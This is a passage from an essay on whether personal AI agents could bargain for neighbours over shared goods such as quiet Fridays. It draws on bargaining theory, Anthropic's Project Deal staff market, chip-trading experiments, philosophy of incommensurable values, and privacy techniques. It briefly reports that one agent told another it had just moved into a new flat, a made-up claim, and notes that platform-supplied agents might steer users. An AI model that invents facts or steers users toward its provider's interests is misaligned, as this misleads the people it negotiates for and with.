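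Suppose an event would disturb 100 residents. The minimum compensation each would accept is between €0 and €60, with an average of €30, and the organiser would pay up to €4,000 in total. The residents' minimums add up to about €3,000, so the event is almost certainly worthwhile. But any resident can claim to be among the most sensitive, and one exaggerated claim among 100 hardly affects whether the event goes ahead. To remove any reason to exaggerate, the organiser would have to pay each resident close to €60, or nearly €6,000 in total.

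Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition against a polluting factory in a nanosecond. Speed would help the agents find one another and demand a single price, but they would still have to find out how much each resident would accept to allow the pollution. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes a related argument about workers whose agents bargain over automation. Even if negotiation cost nothing, each firm would do best by automating, whatever its rivals did, so the main obstacle to a deal is the firms' incentives.

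### Charging people for their price

Krier expects some people to name absurd prices and suggests two remedies. One resembles a tax associated with the economist Arnold Harberger, in which people regularly pay a percentage of whatever price they claim. Someone who says her quiet is worth €10 million would have to pay tax on that amount.

Ana's claim, for example, sets the price for the club. Adding €1 to it brings her €1 more if a deal closes that year, but raises her tax whether or not one closes. With a 5% tax and a 20% chance of a deal, she still gains by exaggerating. With a 30% tax, she would do better to claim less than her true minimum, and would sometimes have to accept a payment that didn't make up for the noise. Claiming her true minimum is best for her only if the tax rate equals the chance of a deal at that price, and whoever sets the tax is unlikely to know that chance.

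The tax also falls on people who tell the truth. At 5%, Ana would pay €3 a year for caring as much as she does about quiet, and Ben would pay 50 cents. Someone who wouldn't sell at any price couldn't state a number.

Under Krier's other remedy, a group that vetoes a project must reimburse everyone who loses by the veto. He has in mind homeowners who block new housing, which keeps rents high for thousands of strangers. It seems fair to make the homeowners pay for those losses, but the strangers then have a reason to exaggerate them. In the courtyard example, Ana could refuse the event only if she paid Ben and Chloe the money they missed out on.

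Both remedies drop the condition that nobody expects to lose by taking part. That can work in principle. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention earlier rules that achieve efficient results without outside money, but leave some people expecting to do worse than they would without trade. Taxes and majority votes also leave some people worse off. But the neighbours' bargain is then no longer purely voluntary, and voluntary bargaining was the main attraction of Coase's approach.

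### Who starts with the right

Coase's farmer loses $3 of crops whether or not he has a right to compensation, because crops have a market price. Quiet has no market price, so what Ana would pay for a quiet Saturday (her willingness to pay) may be much less than what she would demand for giving one up (her willingness to accept).

Suppose she would demand €60 but could afford to pay only €15. Ben and Chloe together value a Saturday of music at €25, whether they are buying it or giving it up.

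| Who has the right at the start | What a deal would require | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana has a right to quiet | Ben and Chloe pay at least €60, but they would pay only €25 | Quiet |
| Ben and Chloe have a right to music | Ana pays at least €25, but she can pay only €15 | Music |

Here the starting right determines what happens in the courtyard even if all three are honest and bargaining is free. An economist would call both results efficient, because neither leaves a further deal that all three would accept.

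Part of the gap between Ana's two figures comes from her budget. Another part may come from the endowment effect, the tendency to demand more for giving something up than one would pay to get it. Krier illustrates the effect of budgets with a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because he needs cash. He also recognises the endowment effect, but leaves open whether agents should correct for it or represent it faithfully. An agent that corrected for it would have to decide that Ana's €60 was a mistake rather than a reflection of how much she valued the quiet.

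Krier suggests giving poorer people vouchers for AI agents, much as a court provides a public defender. That could give Ana as skilled a negotiator as anyone else, but she would still have only €15. Prices reflect both how much people care and how much money they have, so the highest bidder isn't necessarily the person who cares most.

Krier would take the starting rights from existing law and let democratic politics change them where necessary. The neighbours would therefore still need to decide collectively who has a right to what before their agents could bargain, and Ben and Chloe could outvote Ana on that too.

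### A week of haggling at Anthropic

People have begun to test bargaining agents on simpler matters. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the company ran among its staff in San Francisco in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees, usually for less than ten minutes, about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what prices. Each employee then got a Claude agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals in the office's messaging system without consulting anyone. The employees exchanged the actual goods for one run, in which the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

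Anthropic also ran the same market three more times. In two of the four runs, everyone had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People with Opus made about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are sizeable because the average price was about $20. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

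*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which is about supply chains, distinguishes agents that create value from those that transfer it to the other side and those that destroy it through delay or bad deals. The difference in bike prices is a transfer, since the seller's extra $27 came from the buyer. If everyone used Opus, most of these advantages would presumably cancel out, although the extra deals could still leave people better off.

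The employees didn't seem to notice which model they had. They rated the fairness of each deal on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant an even deal and the ends meant a deal unfair to one side or the other. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Averages near the middle can hide deals that were unfair in opposite directions, but the employees also showed no clear preference for either model's results. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. After seeing the results of all four runs, 17 of them preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split consistent with chance.

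This casts doubt on Krier's expectation that users will quickly identify bad agents and abandon them. Outside an experiment, a person sees the price her agent got but not the price another agent would have got. Shahidi and colleagues point to another risk, that a shopping platform supplying the agent may steer the user towards whatever suits the platform.

Some employees asked their agents to be friendly and others told them to bargain hard, but these instructions had no detectable effect. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had named higher asking prices in the interview. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the difference was about $1 and not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics didn't pay significantly less either. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and Anthropic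 notes that another study found people's prompts did influence how well their agents performed.

The agents could follow instructions about style. One, for example, haggled throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy. They had more trouble with facts. One told another employee's agent that it had just moved into a new flat. Another guessed its principal's taste well but bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, which he probably would not have done himself.

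### Similar gains from different bargaining

Prices and satisfaction are weak evidence of how an agent bargains. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied bargaining by having groups of three trade coloured chips. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and $1. A player who valued blue chips at 20 cents could therefore gain by selling them to one who valued them at 90. Players took turns proposing a swap, which the other two accepted or refused.

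The researchers compared 216 people with two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with a purpose-built Bayesian program. The program tracked the probability of each set of values the other players might have, ruled out sets that conflicted with those players' answers, and proposed the swap with the highest expected gain for itself. Each group contained only one kind of player.

| Players | Share of the possible gains | Typical proposal |
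| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 54–69% | Equal numbers of chips |
| GPT-4o | 54–69% | More chips given than requested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% | More chips given than requested |
| Bayesian program | 74–80% | Fewer chips given than requested |

People and GPT-4o did about equally well but bargained differently. People often refused one another's even swaps, while GPT-4o made generous offers that other copies of GPT-4o readily accepted. In a group of copies, whatever one gives away, another receives, so the group's total doesn't show how much a copy loses by being generous. If an agent bargained this way for Ana against a tougher agent, it might give away too much. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may be less generous, but a developer would still have to check how an agent bargains as well as how much it wins.

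### Who wants a delegate?

Many of the same researchers then let people use AI in this game. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played three games in groups of three. An agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash offered a different kind of help in each game. As an advisor, it recommended a move that the player could change. As a coach, it commented on a move the player had planned. As a delegate, it made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Players could also ignore the AI on any turn.

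| Kind of help | Group's gains, compared with people without AI | Players who would choose it next time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advisor | +0.6 points | 44% |
| Coach | +2.6 points | 15% |
| Delegate | +8.4 points | 19% |
| None | 53.7% of the possible gains | 21% |

The improvement with the delegate is uncertain. It is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.03) but not after correcting for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). Also, the figures for people without AI came from the earlier experiment, although the recruitment, pay and interface were the same.

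Players who never used the delegate to make an offer may have benefited from others' use of it. They captured an average of 21.8% of their group's possible gains, compared with 17.9% for people in groups without AI. This difference isn't significant after correction either (p = 0.16), and players chose whether to use the delegate, so those who didn't may have differed in other ways. Zhu and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that people tend to swap chips one for one, whereas the delegate proposed larger, uneven trades that left both sides better off. When the same agent acted as an advisor, it could recommend such trades, but players sent its offers unchanged only 71% of the time.

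Players nevertheless used the delegate for only about half of their offers and a quarter of their responses. Zhu and colleagues see a mismatch between what people prefer and what serves them best. That may be true for the group as a whole, but individual players had less reason to delegate, because those who did captured 20.1% of the gains, slightly less than those who didn't. Nobody had told players that the agent bargained better than people on average, and several said they wanted to stay in control or didn't trust AI. Zhu and colleagues suggest that users might be more willing to delegate if they had a short time to veto the agent's moves.

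### When the neighbours have to live together

In these trials, agents traded things that only one person would own. If one employee buys a snowboard from another, their colleagues have no reason to object. Music or quiet in the courtyard affects all three neighbours, so Ben could let Chloe pay Ana and enjoy the evening for free. No one in the trials could free-ride like this, and no decision required everyone's consent.

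They also set in advance what each party could keep without a deal. An employee who disliked an offer kept her snowboard, and a player who refused a swap kept his chips. But if the neighbours' agents fail to agree, there will still be either music or quiet on Saturday. Ana may also be in a weaker position than the other two, and *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports that language-model agents performed poorly in asymmetric bargaining tasks.

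Ana, Ben and Chloe may also pass each other on the stairs for years, whereas the players in a chip game never meet and finish after nine turns. A tough agent could win Ana €10 but make Ben and Chloe much less friendly towards her. One Anthropic employee asked his agent to be nice because the buyers and sellers were his coworkers. The experiment recorded prices and satisfaction but not whether anyone's working relationships changed.

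Finally, the preferences the agents represented were unusually simple. The researchers set the value of every chip, and sellers told Claude their minimum prices. Shahidi and colleagues point out that selling a home involves little more than price and speed, while buying one may involve dozens of considerations. Nobody in either setting had to bargain over something they thought was wrong to sell, as Ana might have to with her Fridays.

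Krier expects personal agents to start with everyday conflicts such as an office thermostat or shared space in a block of flats. These conflicts would suit a harder trial. Researchers could randomly assign the right to set an office's temperature, let the agents bargain over it for several months, and compare the resulting temperatures. If offices stayed warmer when the right went to people who like warmth, then who held the right at the start would have mattered even though the agents made bargaining easy. Interviews could then help show whether the reason was money, private information, or a reluctance to pay a colleague for something people felt they already deserved.

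## Whether private values can be negotiated in public and stay distinct

The people in the bargaining trials traded snowboards and coloured chips, which they were willing to give up for a good enough offer. Ana may not feel that way about her Fridays. To bargain over them in the ordinary way, her agent would have to describe her observance, make it comparable with what Ben and Chloe want, disclose some of it, and let them make offers for it. Each step can lose part of what the observance means to her.

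An instruction can leave out what someone needs to know to apply it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) gives the example of an AI told to "be helpful" when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. The instruction doesn't settle whether helping means giving the answers, explaining the ideas or refusing. Similarly, "keep Fridays quiet for Ana" leaves unclear whether a few friends may talk in the courtyard.

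Values lose more of their meaning when they are compared. Edelman and colleagues describe how a person's wish for meaningful connection becomes engagement figures for a recommender system, daily active users for the company that runs it, and quarterly revenue for investors. Ana's observance could likewise become "quiet, Friday", then a score of nine out of ten, then a sum in euros.

Disclosure is hard to undo. An offer can also do damage even if Ana refuses it, because it implies that she might sell the evening.

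But an agent doesn't have to take all four steps. It can reveal that Fridays matter but refuse to trade them, or trade other evenings without explaining why it kept Fridays.

### Values without a common unit

Suppose Ana is choosing between a job as a teacher and a job as a translator, and thinks neither is better. An extra €100 a year for teaching would probably leave her undecided, though it would settle the matter if the two jobs were exactly equal. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), treated this pattern, in which neither option is better and slightly improving one doesn't make it better than the other, as the mark of incommensurability. No utility function can represent it, because the function would have to give both jobs the same number, and the raise would then give teaching a higher one. An agent that fits a utility function to Ana's choices would therefore record her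 hesitation as indifference.

The philosopher Ruth Chang accepts that such options are not better, worse or equal, but argues that they can still be compared because they can be "on a par". One of her arguments compares Mozart's creativity with Michelangelo's. Mozart was clearly more creative than a hopeless painter. A series of painters, each slightly more creative than the last, could lead from that painter to Michelangelo. A slight improvement shouldn't turn a painter we can compare with Mozart into one we can't, so we can compare Mozart with Michelangelo too. The argument resembles the puzzle in which removing one grain at a time never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, and some philosophers think that hard cases like this only show that "better" is vague.

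If Chang is right, an agent can help Ana compare options without an exchange rate between them. For example, it could tell her that Ben's offer of a free coffee is worth less than her observance without calculating how many coffees would be worth more. When the options are closer in value, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant should help the person make an informed choice and not pretend to know which is best.

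Ana, however, would refuse to sell her Fridays, not hesitate over them, and Raz explained such refusals separately. He observed that many people would be indignant if offered money to spend a month away from their spouse, although they might take a job that kept them away just as long. Raz thought that refusing to put a price on companionship is part of being a companion, so someone who named a fee would show that she had a different kind of relationship.

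If Ana turns down a Friday shift that pays €80, she shows that keeping her observance is worth at least €80 in lost wages to her. An economist could say she has put a price on it, but her choice doesn't show that Ben could buy the evening for €80, or for any other sum. An agent that entered €80 as her price would confuse what she gives up to keep the observance with what she would accept to break it. Even if she would refuse any sum, the observance need not be absolute. If Chloe collapsed in the courtyard, Ana might well break off to drive her to hospital, and her reason would be that Chloe needed help rather than any prospect of payment.

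### Offers that offend

Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied how people react to such exchanges in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000). In one version of their scenario, a hospital administrator had to choose between paying for an operation to save a young boy's life and spending the money on the hospital's other needs. Tetlock calls this a taboo trade-off, because it sets something people hold sacred against money. In another version, the administrator could save only one of two boys, which is a tragic trade-off between two sacred things. Participants thought better of him if he deliberated at length over which boy to save, but worse of him if he deliberated at length over whether to spend the money on the boy, even if he then chose to save him.

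If neighbours react similarly, Ben's agent could cause offence just by asking what Ana would charge for a Friday. Agents make this more likely because they can send fifty offers in the time a person takes to decide against sending one. Ana's own agent could also offend her by considering the offers. She might be less troubled by a record of it refusing at once than by one of it holding out for forty rounds.

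These were judgments about a fictional administrator, and people's sense of what is taboo can shift. Tetlock later reported that some opponents of a market in organs relented when told that it would save lives and include safeguards for the poor. People may also call something sacred to get a better deal. Ben's agent can't tell from a refusal alone whether Ana is sincere or bluffing, so a rule that made her prove her sincerity would push her to disclose the observance.

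### When the measure replaces the value

Ana could also come to see her own value in the reduced form that other people see. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes two travellers on holiday who refused to go to the opera because it wouldn't add enough steps to their fitness trackers. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided steps mattered more than art.

He defines value capture in three parts. Someone has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Her surroundings present her with an explicit version of them, usually simplified or turned into a number. That version comes to dominate her reasoning without her adapting it to her own circumstances. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he summarizes the last part as "the simplified version takes over".

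Nguyen's main example comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the rankings of US law schools published by *US News*. Before the rankings, applicants compared schools with different missions, such as legal research or service to a poor community, and had to think about what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, most assumed the highest-ranked school was the best one for them. Schools that kept an unusual mission dropped in the rankings and lost donations and applicants, so most gave it up. Nguyen notes that the schools may have kept the same values and only responded to incentives, but many of the students seem to have changed what they cared about.

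A person can use a number without value capture. She can count her steps for three months, ask whether she feels healthier, and stop if she doesn't. In a less obvious kind of capture, a person still describes her values as before but uses the number to judge whether she is living up to them. An academic may still say that she cares about truth while judging each of her articles by its citations. Ana might likewise still say that her observance matters, but judge each Friday by her agent's report that it secured four hours of quiet, even if she spent them resenting Ben.

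On this account, the harm is that a standard measure doesn't fit the person. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he first tried to advance up the usual difficulty scale, which made him miserable. He enjoyed the sport again after he began looking for elegant climbs. People can adjust their values this way when they notice how living by them feels, but an institution designs its measure to count everyone alike. Nguyen doesn't think value capture is always wrong, since a ready-made goal can get someone exercising. He is undecided about whether it violates autonomy, because many people choose it. A stored preference profile could plausibly capture people's values too, but this is unproven, because his cases involve rankings, trackers and social media rather than AI agents.

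### Agreement without shared reasons

Ana may not have to reduce her value to anything, because Ben and Chloe can accept quiet Fridays without knowing why she wants them. Ben might agree because he likes to get on with his neighbours, and Chloe because she wants a protected evening of her own. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. For example, people can agree that the law should protect an endangered species, some because they believe in duties to animals and others because they hope to find new medicines.

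Leaving out Ana's reason keeps it private but makes the rule narrower, so the agreement works less well in new cases. If one of her holidays falls on a Tuesday, Ben's and Chloe's reasons for accepting quiet Fridays don't justify extending the rule to that day.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies each support the same basic principles of justice from within their own view. He contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that lasts only while neither side is strong enough to win. If Ben accepts quiet Fridays only because he needs Ana's consent for a Saturday event, he will probably reopen the question once the event is over. If he thinks everybody should have one evening they can rely on, he has a reason to keep the rule afterwards. His agent would behave the same way in either case until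 the event is over.

Sometimes people do have to give reasons in public. Jürgen Habermas, in *Religion in the Public Sphere* (2006), argued that citizens may use religious arguments in public debate, but that parliaments, courts and officials should rely only on reasons in a language that all citizens can share. Somebody therefore has to translate religious reasons before they can support a law, and he asked secular citizens to help. The usual objection is that this burdens believers more, because they have to find a second set of reasons while secular citizens can mostly use the ones they have. The philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff added that many believers think their faith requires them to base decisions about justice on it, so they would have to live differently to argue on other grounds. Habermas tried to meet the objection by applying the requirement only to institutions, but a believer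 who wants a law still needs the translation.

In a negotiation among three neighbours, unlike in a parliament, Ana has no duty to translate her reasons. Her agent might do so anyway, because "Ana needs a restful evening" is tactful and likely to persuade. Ben could then offer to buy her good earplugs, which would solve the problem as her agent described it, but perhaps not the problem she has. The translation has therefore changed what counts as meeting her request.

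### A graph of wiser values

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman, in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, propose a way to combine people's values without pricing them or counting votes. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a real conversation. Only the second criterion expresses something she cares about beyond the choice of restaurant.

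They build what they call a moral graph:

1. A chatbot asks each participant what they pay attention to when they make a certain kind of choice. It turns the answers into a card with a title, a short summary and a list of those things.
2. A language model writes stories in which a person moves from the value on one card to the value on another, in a context such as advising someone in distress.
3. Participants say whether the person in the story became wiser. If most say yes, the graph gains an arrow from the first value to the second for that context.
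4. PageRank, an algorithm created for ranking web pages, scores the values. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, then D gains from both judgments.

Here, a value is "wiser" than an older one in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the older one there, because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it against something else. For example, a person who used to weigh honesty against tact might come to choose by respect for the listener, and use that to decide when each should come first.

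The trial had 500 participants, representative of Americans by age, sex and political affiliation. Each thought about how ChatGPT should answer one of three people: a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of participants ended up with a card, including some who had begun with a slogan. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had a fair place in the graph.

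Women who had had or considered an abortion expressed the value "Informed Autonomy" most often. As more judgments came in, it rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly when the researchers simply counted direct votes. So a graph may help an unusual view survive by letting relevant experience count without anyone having to appoint experts, although this is one value on one topic.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change seem like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman acknowledge that participants may have adopted the model's bias. Giving other participants an equally good story for the opposite change would help test this. The participants were also advising a chatbot and had nothing of their own to give up. Ben might agree that considerate neighbours are wiser and still want his music. The researchers expect that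 some conflicts are really about power and will produce cycles, which their method can't resolve. They suggest voting or separate models in those cases.

The interviews raise the translation problem again. The chatbot has instructions to look behind rules and slogans for what a person pays attention to. The researchers compare the rule "follow the word of the religious leader" with a value about helping someone find people with more life experience. Some believers would accept the value as a good account of why they listen to a religious leader. But if Ana keeps her observance because she believes that God commands it, a card about calm and reflection would omit the command. Most participants were happy with their cards, but the overall result can't show whether most people with this objection were among the tenth who were unhappy.

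The researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph. In their later paper, Edelman and colleagues group it with several other structured ways of representing values and describe these approaches as still mostly theoretical.

### Norms for an agent's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't try to merge people's values. They propose that the people affected by an AI system should negotiate norms for the role it plays, as society already does for drivers. Agents for neighbours might have to follow norms such as these:

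- Don't ask another agent for its principal's reasons.
- Don't invent a reason for your own principal.
- Don't repeat an offer that the other side has called unacceptable.

Ana, Ben and Chloe could agree on all three without agreeing on how much an observance is worth compared with an evening of records. The proposal is contractualist, meaning that norms get their authority from fair agreement among the people they affect. The researchers favour a more demanding version, in which each norm must be justifiable to everyone on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. This requirement can override a majority. If most users would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, copyright holders might still have a veto, because respecting people includes taking their claims to their work seriously. Ana could ask for a similar veto over Fridays.

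The difficulty comes when people disagree. The researchers suggest that each party can run its own AI system if the system hardly affects anyone else, but that doesn't help in a shared courtyard. They also suggest using the norms that people would have agreed to, which would avoid much of the negotiation. But then somebody has to work out what Ana would have accepted, and an agent that doesn't know about her observance could easily conclude that she would have accepted music until eight. Hypothetical agreement is safest for norms that protect people whatever their reasons, like the three above.

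### What an outcome gives away

A norm against asking for reasons doesn't stop other agents from working them out. In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that an outsider could infer parts of an agent's hidden profile by making ordinary requests and observing its choices, without access to its records. For example, an agent that keeps choosing vegetarian restaurants when nobody has mentioned diet suggests that its user may be vegetarian, even if its provider keeps the database secure. Defences applied to the agent's individual responses left much of this leakage in place. Stronger controls reduced it but also made the agent less useful to its user.

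Ana may also object to what her agent infers in the first place. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer about them from their own chat histories. The participants rated 215 inferences. Their comfort averaged 4.0 out of 5, and they were more often curious than upset, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Surprise made a large difference:

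| Inference or recipient | Average comfort, out of 5 |
| --- | --- |
| **How the inference seemed** | |
| Neither intrusive nor surprising | 4.8 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 3.2 |
| Intrusive and surprising | 1.7 |
| **Who would use it** | |
| The AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.8 |
| Advertisers, to choose ads | 2.6 |
| Other companies' tools, to act for the user | 2.3 |

Of the 166 inferences that participants rated as accurate, they thought 23 were not useful for the system to know. Some participants wanted to approve each action that an outside tool took based on an inference, though Monteiro and colleagues recognise that constant requests would become a burden. The sample was small, fairly young and very familiar with AI. The study also paired each recipient with a single use, so it can't show whether participants objected to advertisers having the information or to its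 use for advertising. It didn't cover neighbours, who have no commercial interest in Ana but will meet her in person. Before acting on a guess with anyone else, her agent could at least show her that it has inferred she may keep an observance, and what in her calendar suggested it.

With a cryptographic technique called secure multiparty computation, the three agents could calculate the result of a vote without seeing one another's ballots. The technique hides everything except the result and whatever someone can deduce from it. If Ben and Chloe compare their votes afterwards, they can deduce Ana's whenever it affected the result. Suppose they both vote for music, Ana votes for quiet, and the agents announce only the winner. Under majority rule, music wins, and Ben and Chloe learn nothing about Ana's vote because music would have won either way. If a single vote for quiet were enough to block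 the music, quiet would win, and they would know that Ana had voted for it.

Differential privacy addresses this by adding randomness, so that no one person's data affects the result very much. A parameter ε sets the limit:

P(quiet | Ana asks for it) ≤ e^ε × P(quiet | she doesn't),

and the same limit applies to every other result and with the two cases swapped. Suppose Ben starts out thinking it equally likely that Ana asked or didn't. With ε = 1, seeing a quiet Friday can make him at most 73% sure that she asked. But the limit also applies to what her request achieves. If a Friday would have been quiet 10% of the time without it, her request can raise that to no more than 27%. To raise the chance of quiet from 1% to 99%, she would need an ε of about 4.6, and a quiet Friday could then make Ben 99% sure.

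Differential privacy works much better when the result doesn't need to depend on any one person's data. A building with 100 residents could publish the number who want quiet Fridays after adding a random error, whose average size would be one person at ε = 1. The total would still be useful, and nobody could confidently tell from it whether Ana was included. But Monteiro and colleagues note that differential privacy can't fully protect people from what a model infers by combining many harmless facts, or from information that reaches the wrong setting.

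Ana can hide her reason more easily than her wish, because she could want a quiet Friday for many reasons. The details of her request can narrow them down. If the quiet began at sunset and moved with the seasons, Ben could probably guess her reason. Asking for quiet all evening would reveal less, but Ben and Chloe would lose some music that wouldn't have disturbed the observance.

### Ana's Friday in four forms

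Her agent could present the same claim as a price, a vote, a fixed limit or a public reason.

| Form of the claim | What the neighbours learn | What can be traded | What remains hers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A price of €500 | That enough money would buy the evening | Friday itself | Her reason, and the money if she sells |
| A vote for quiet | Her wish, if they see the count | Nothing, unless the rules let people trade votes | Her reason, but not the evening |
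| A fixed limit on Fridays | That Friday is not for sale | The other six evenings | The evening and her reason |
| A public reason | As much as she chooses to explain | Other ways of meeting that reason | Whatever she leaves out |

The price gives her the weakest protection. Krier's economic mode requires a number, and someone with a large enough budget can always meet it. If someone pays her €500, music plays during her observance and she has money she didn't want. Raising the number to €5,000 makes this less likely, but Ben can then infer that something unusual is at stake. If the agents can enter "no price", the problem goes away, but the claim is then a fixed limit.

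A vote can reveal her preference without giving her what she wants. If music wins two to one, Ben and Chloe can tell from the count that she voted for quiet.

A fixed limit fits Ana's value best, because it treats Friday as something she won't exchange. It works only if Ben and Chloe accept it. The rule suggested by Nozick's idea lets each neighbour protect one quiet evening, so the three choices can never clash. But Ben might say that he wants to protect an evening for music, and that a rule protecting only quiet favours Ana. If he chose Friday, the two fixed limits would conflict, and the neighbours would need some further reason to put one first.

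A public reason can help here, and it can differ from Ana's private one. Her agent could say that everyone who shares the courtyard should have one quiet evening they can count on. Ana can sincerely accept that reason, and so can someone with a migraine or a baby. The reason also addresses part of Ben's complaint, since he can play records indoors on headphones, while Ana can't make the courtyard quiet by herself. He may still feel that listening alone isn't the same.

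The best arrangement for Ana is probably a fixed limit on Friday, supported by that general reason, with the other evenings open to votes and trades. Ben and Chloe would learn that Friday matters to her, and she could decide whether to tell them why. If she doesn't, they can't take her specific reason into account. When one of her holidays falls on a Tuesday, neither the limit nor the general reason will cover it. She will have to trade another evening for it, ask for a favour without explaining, or tell them about her observance.
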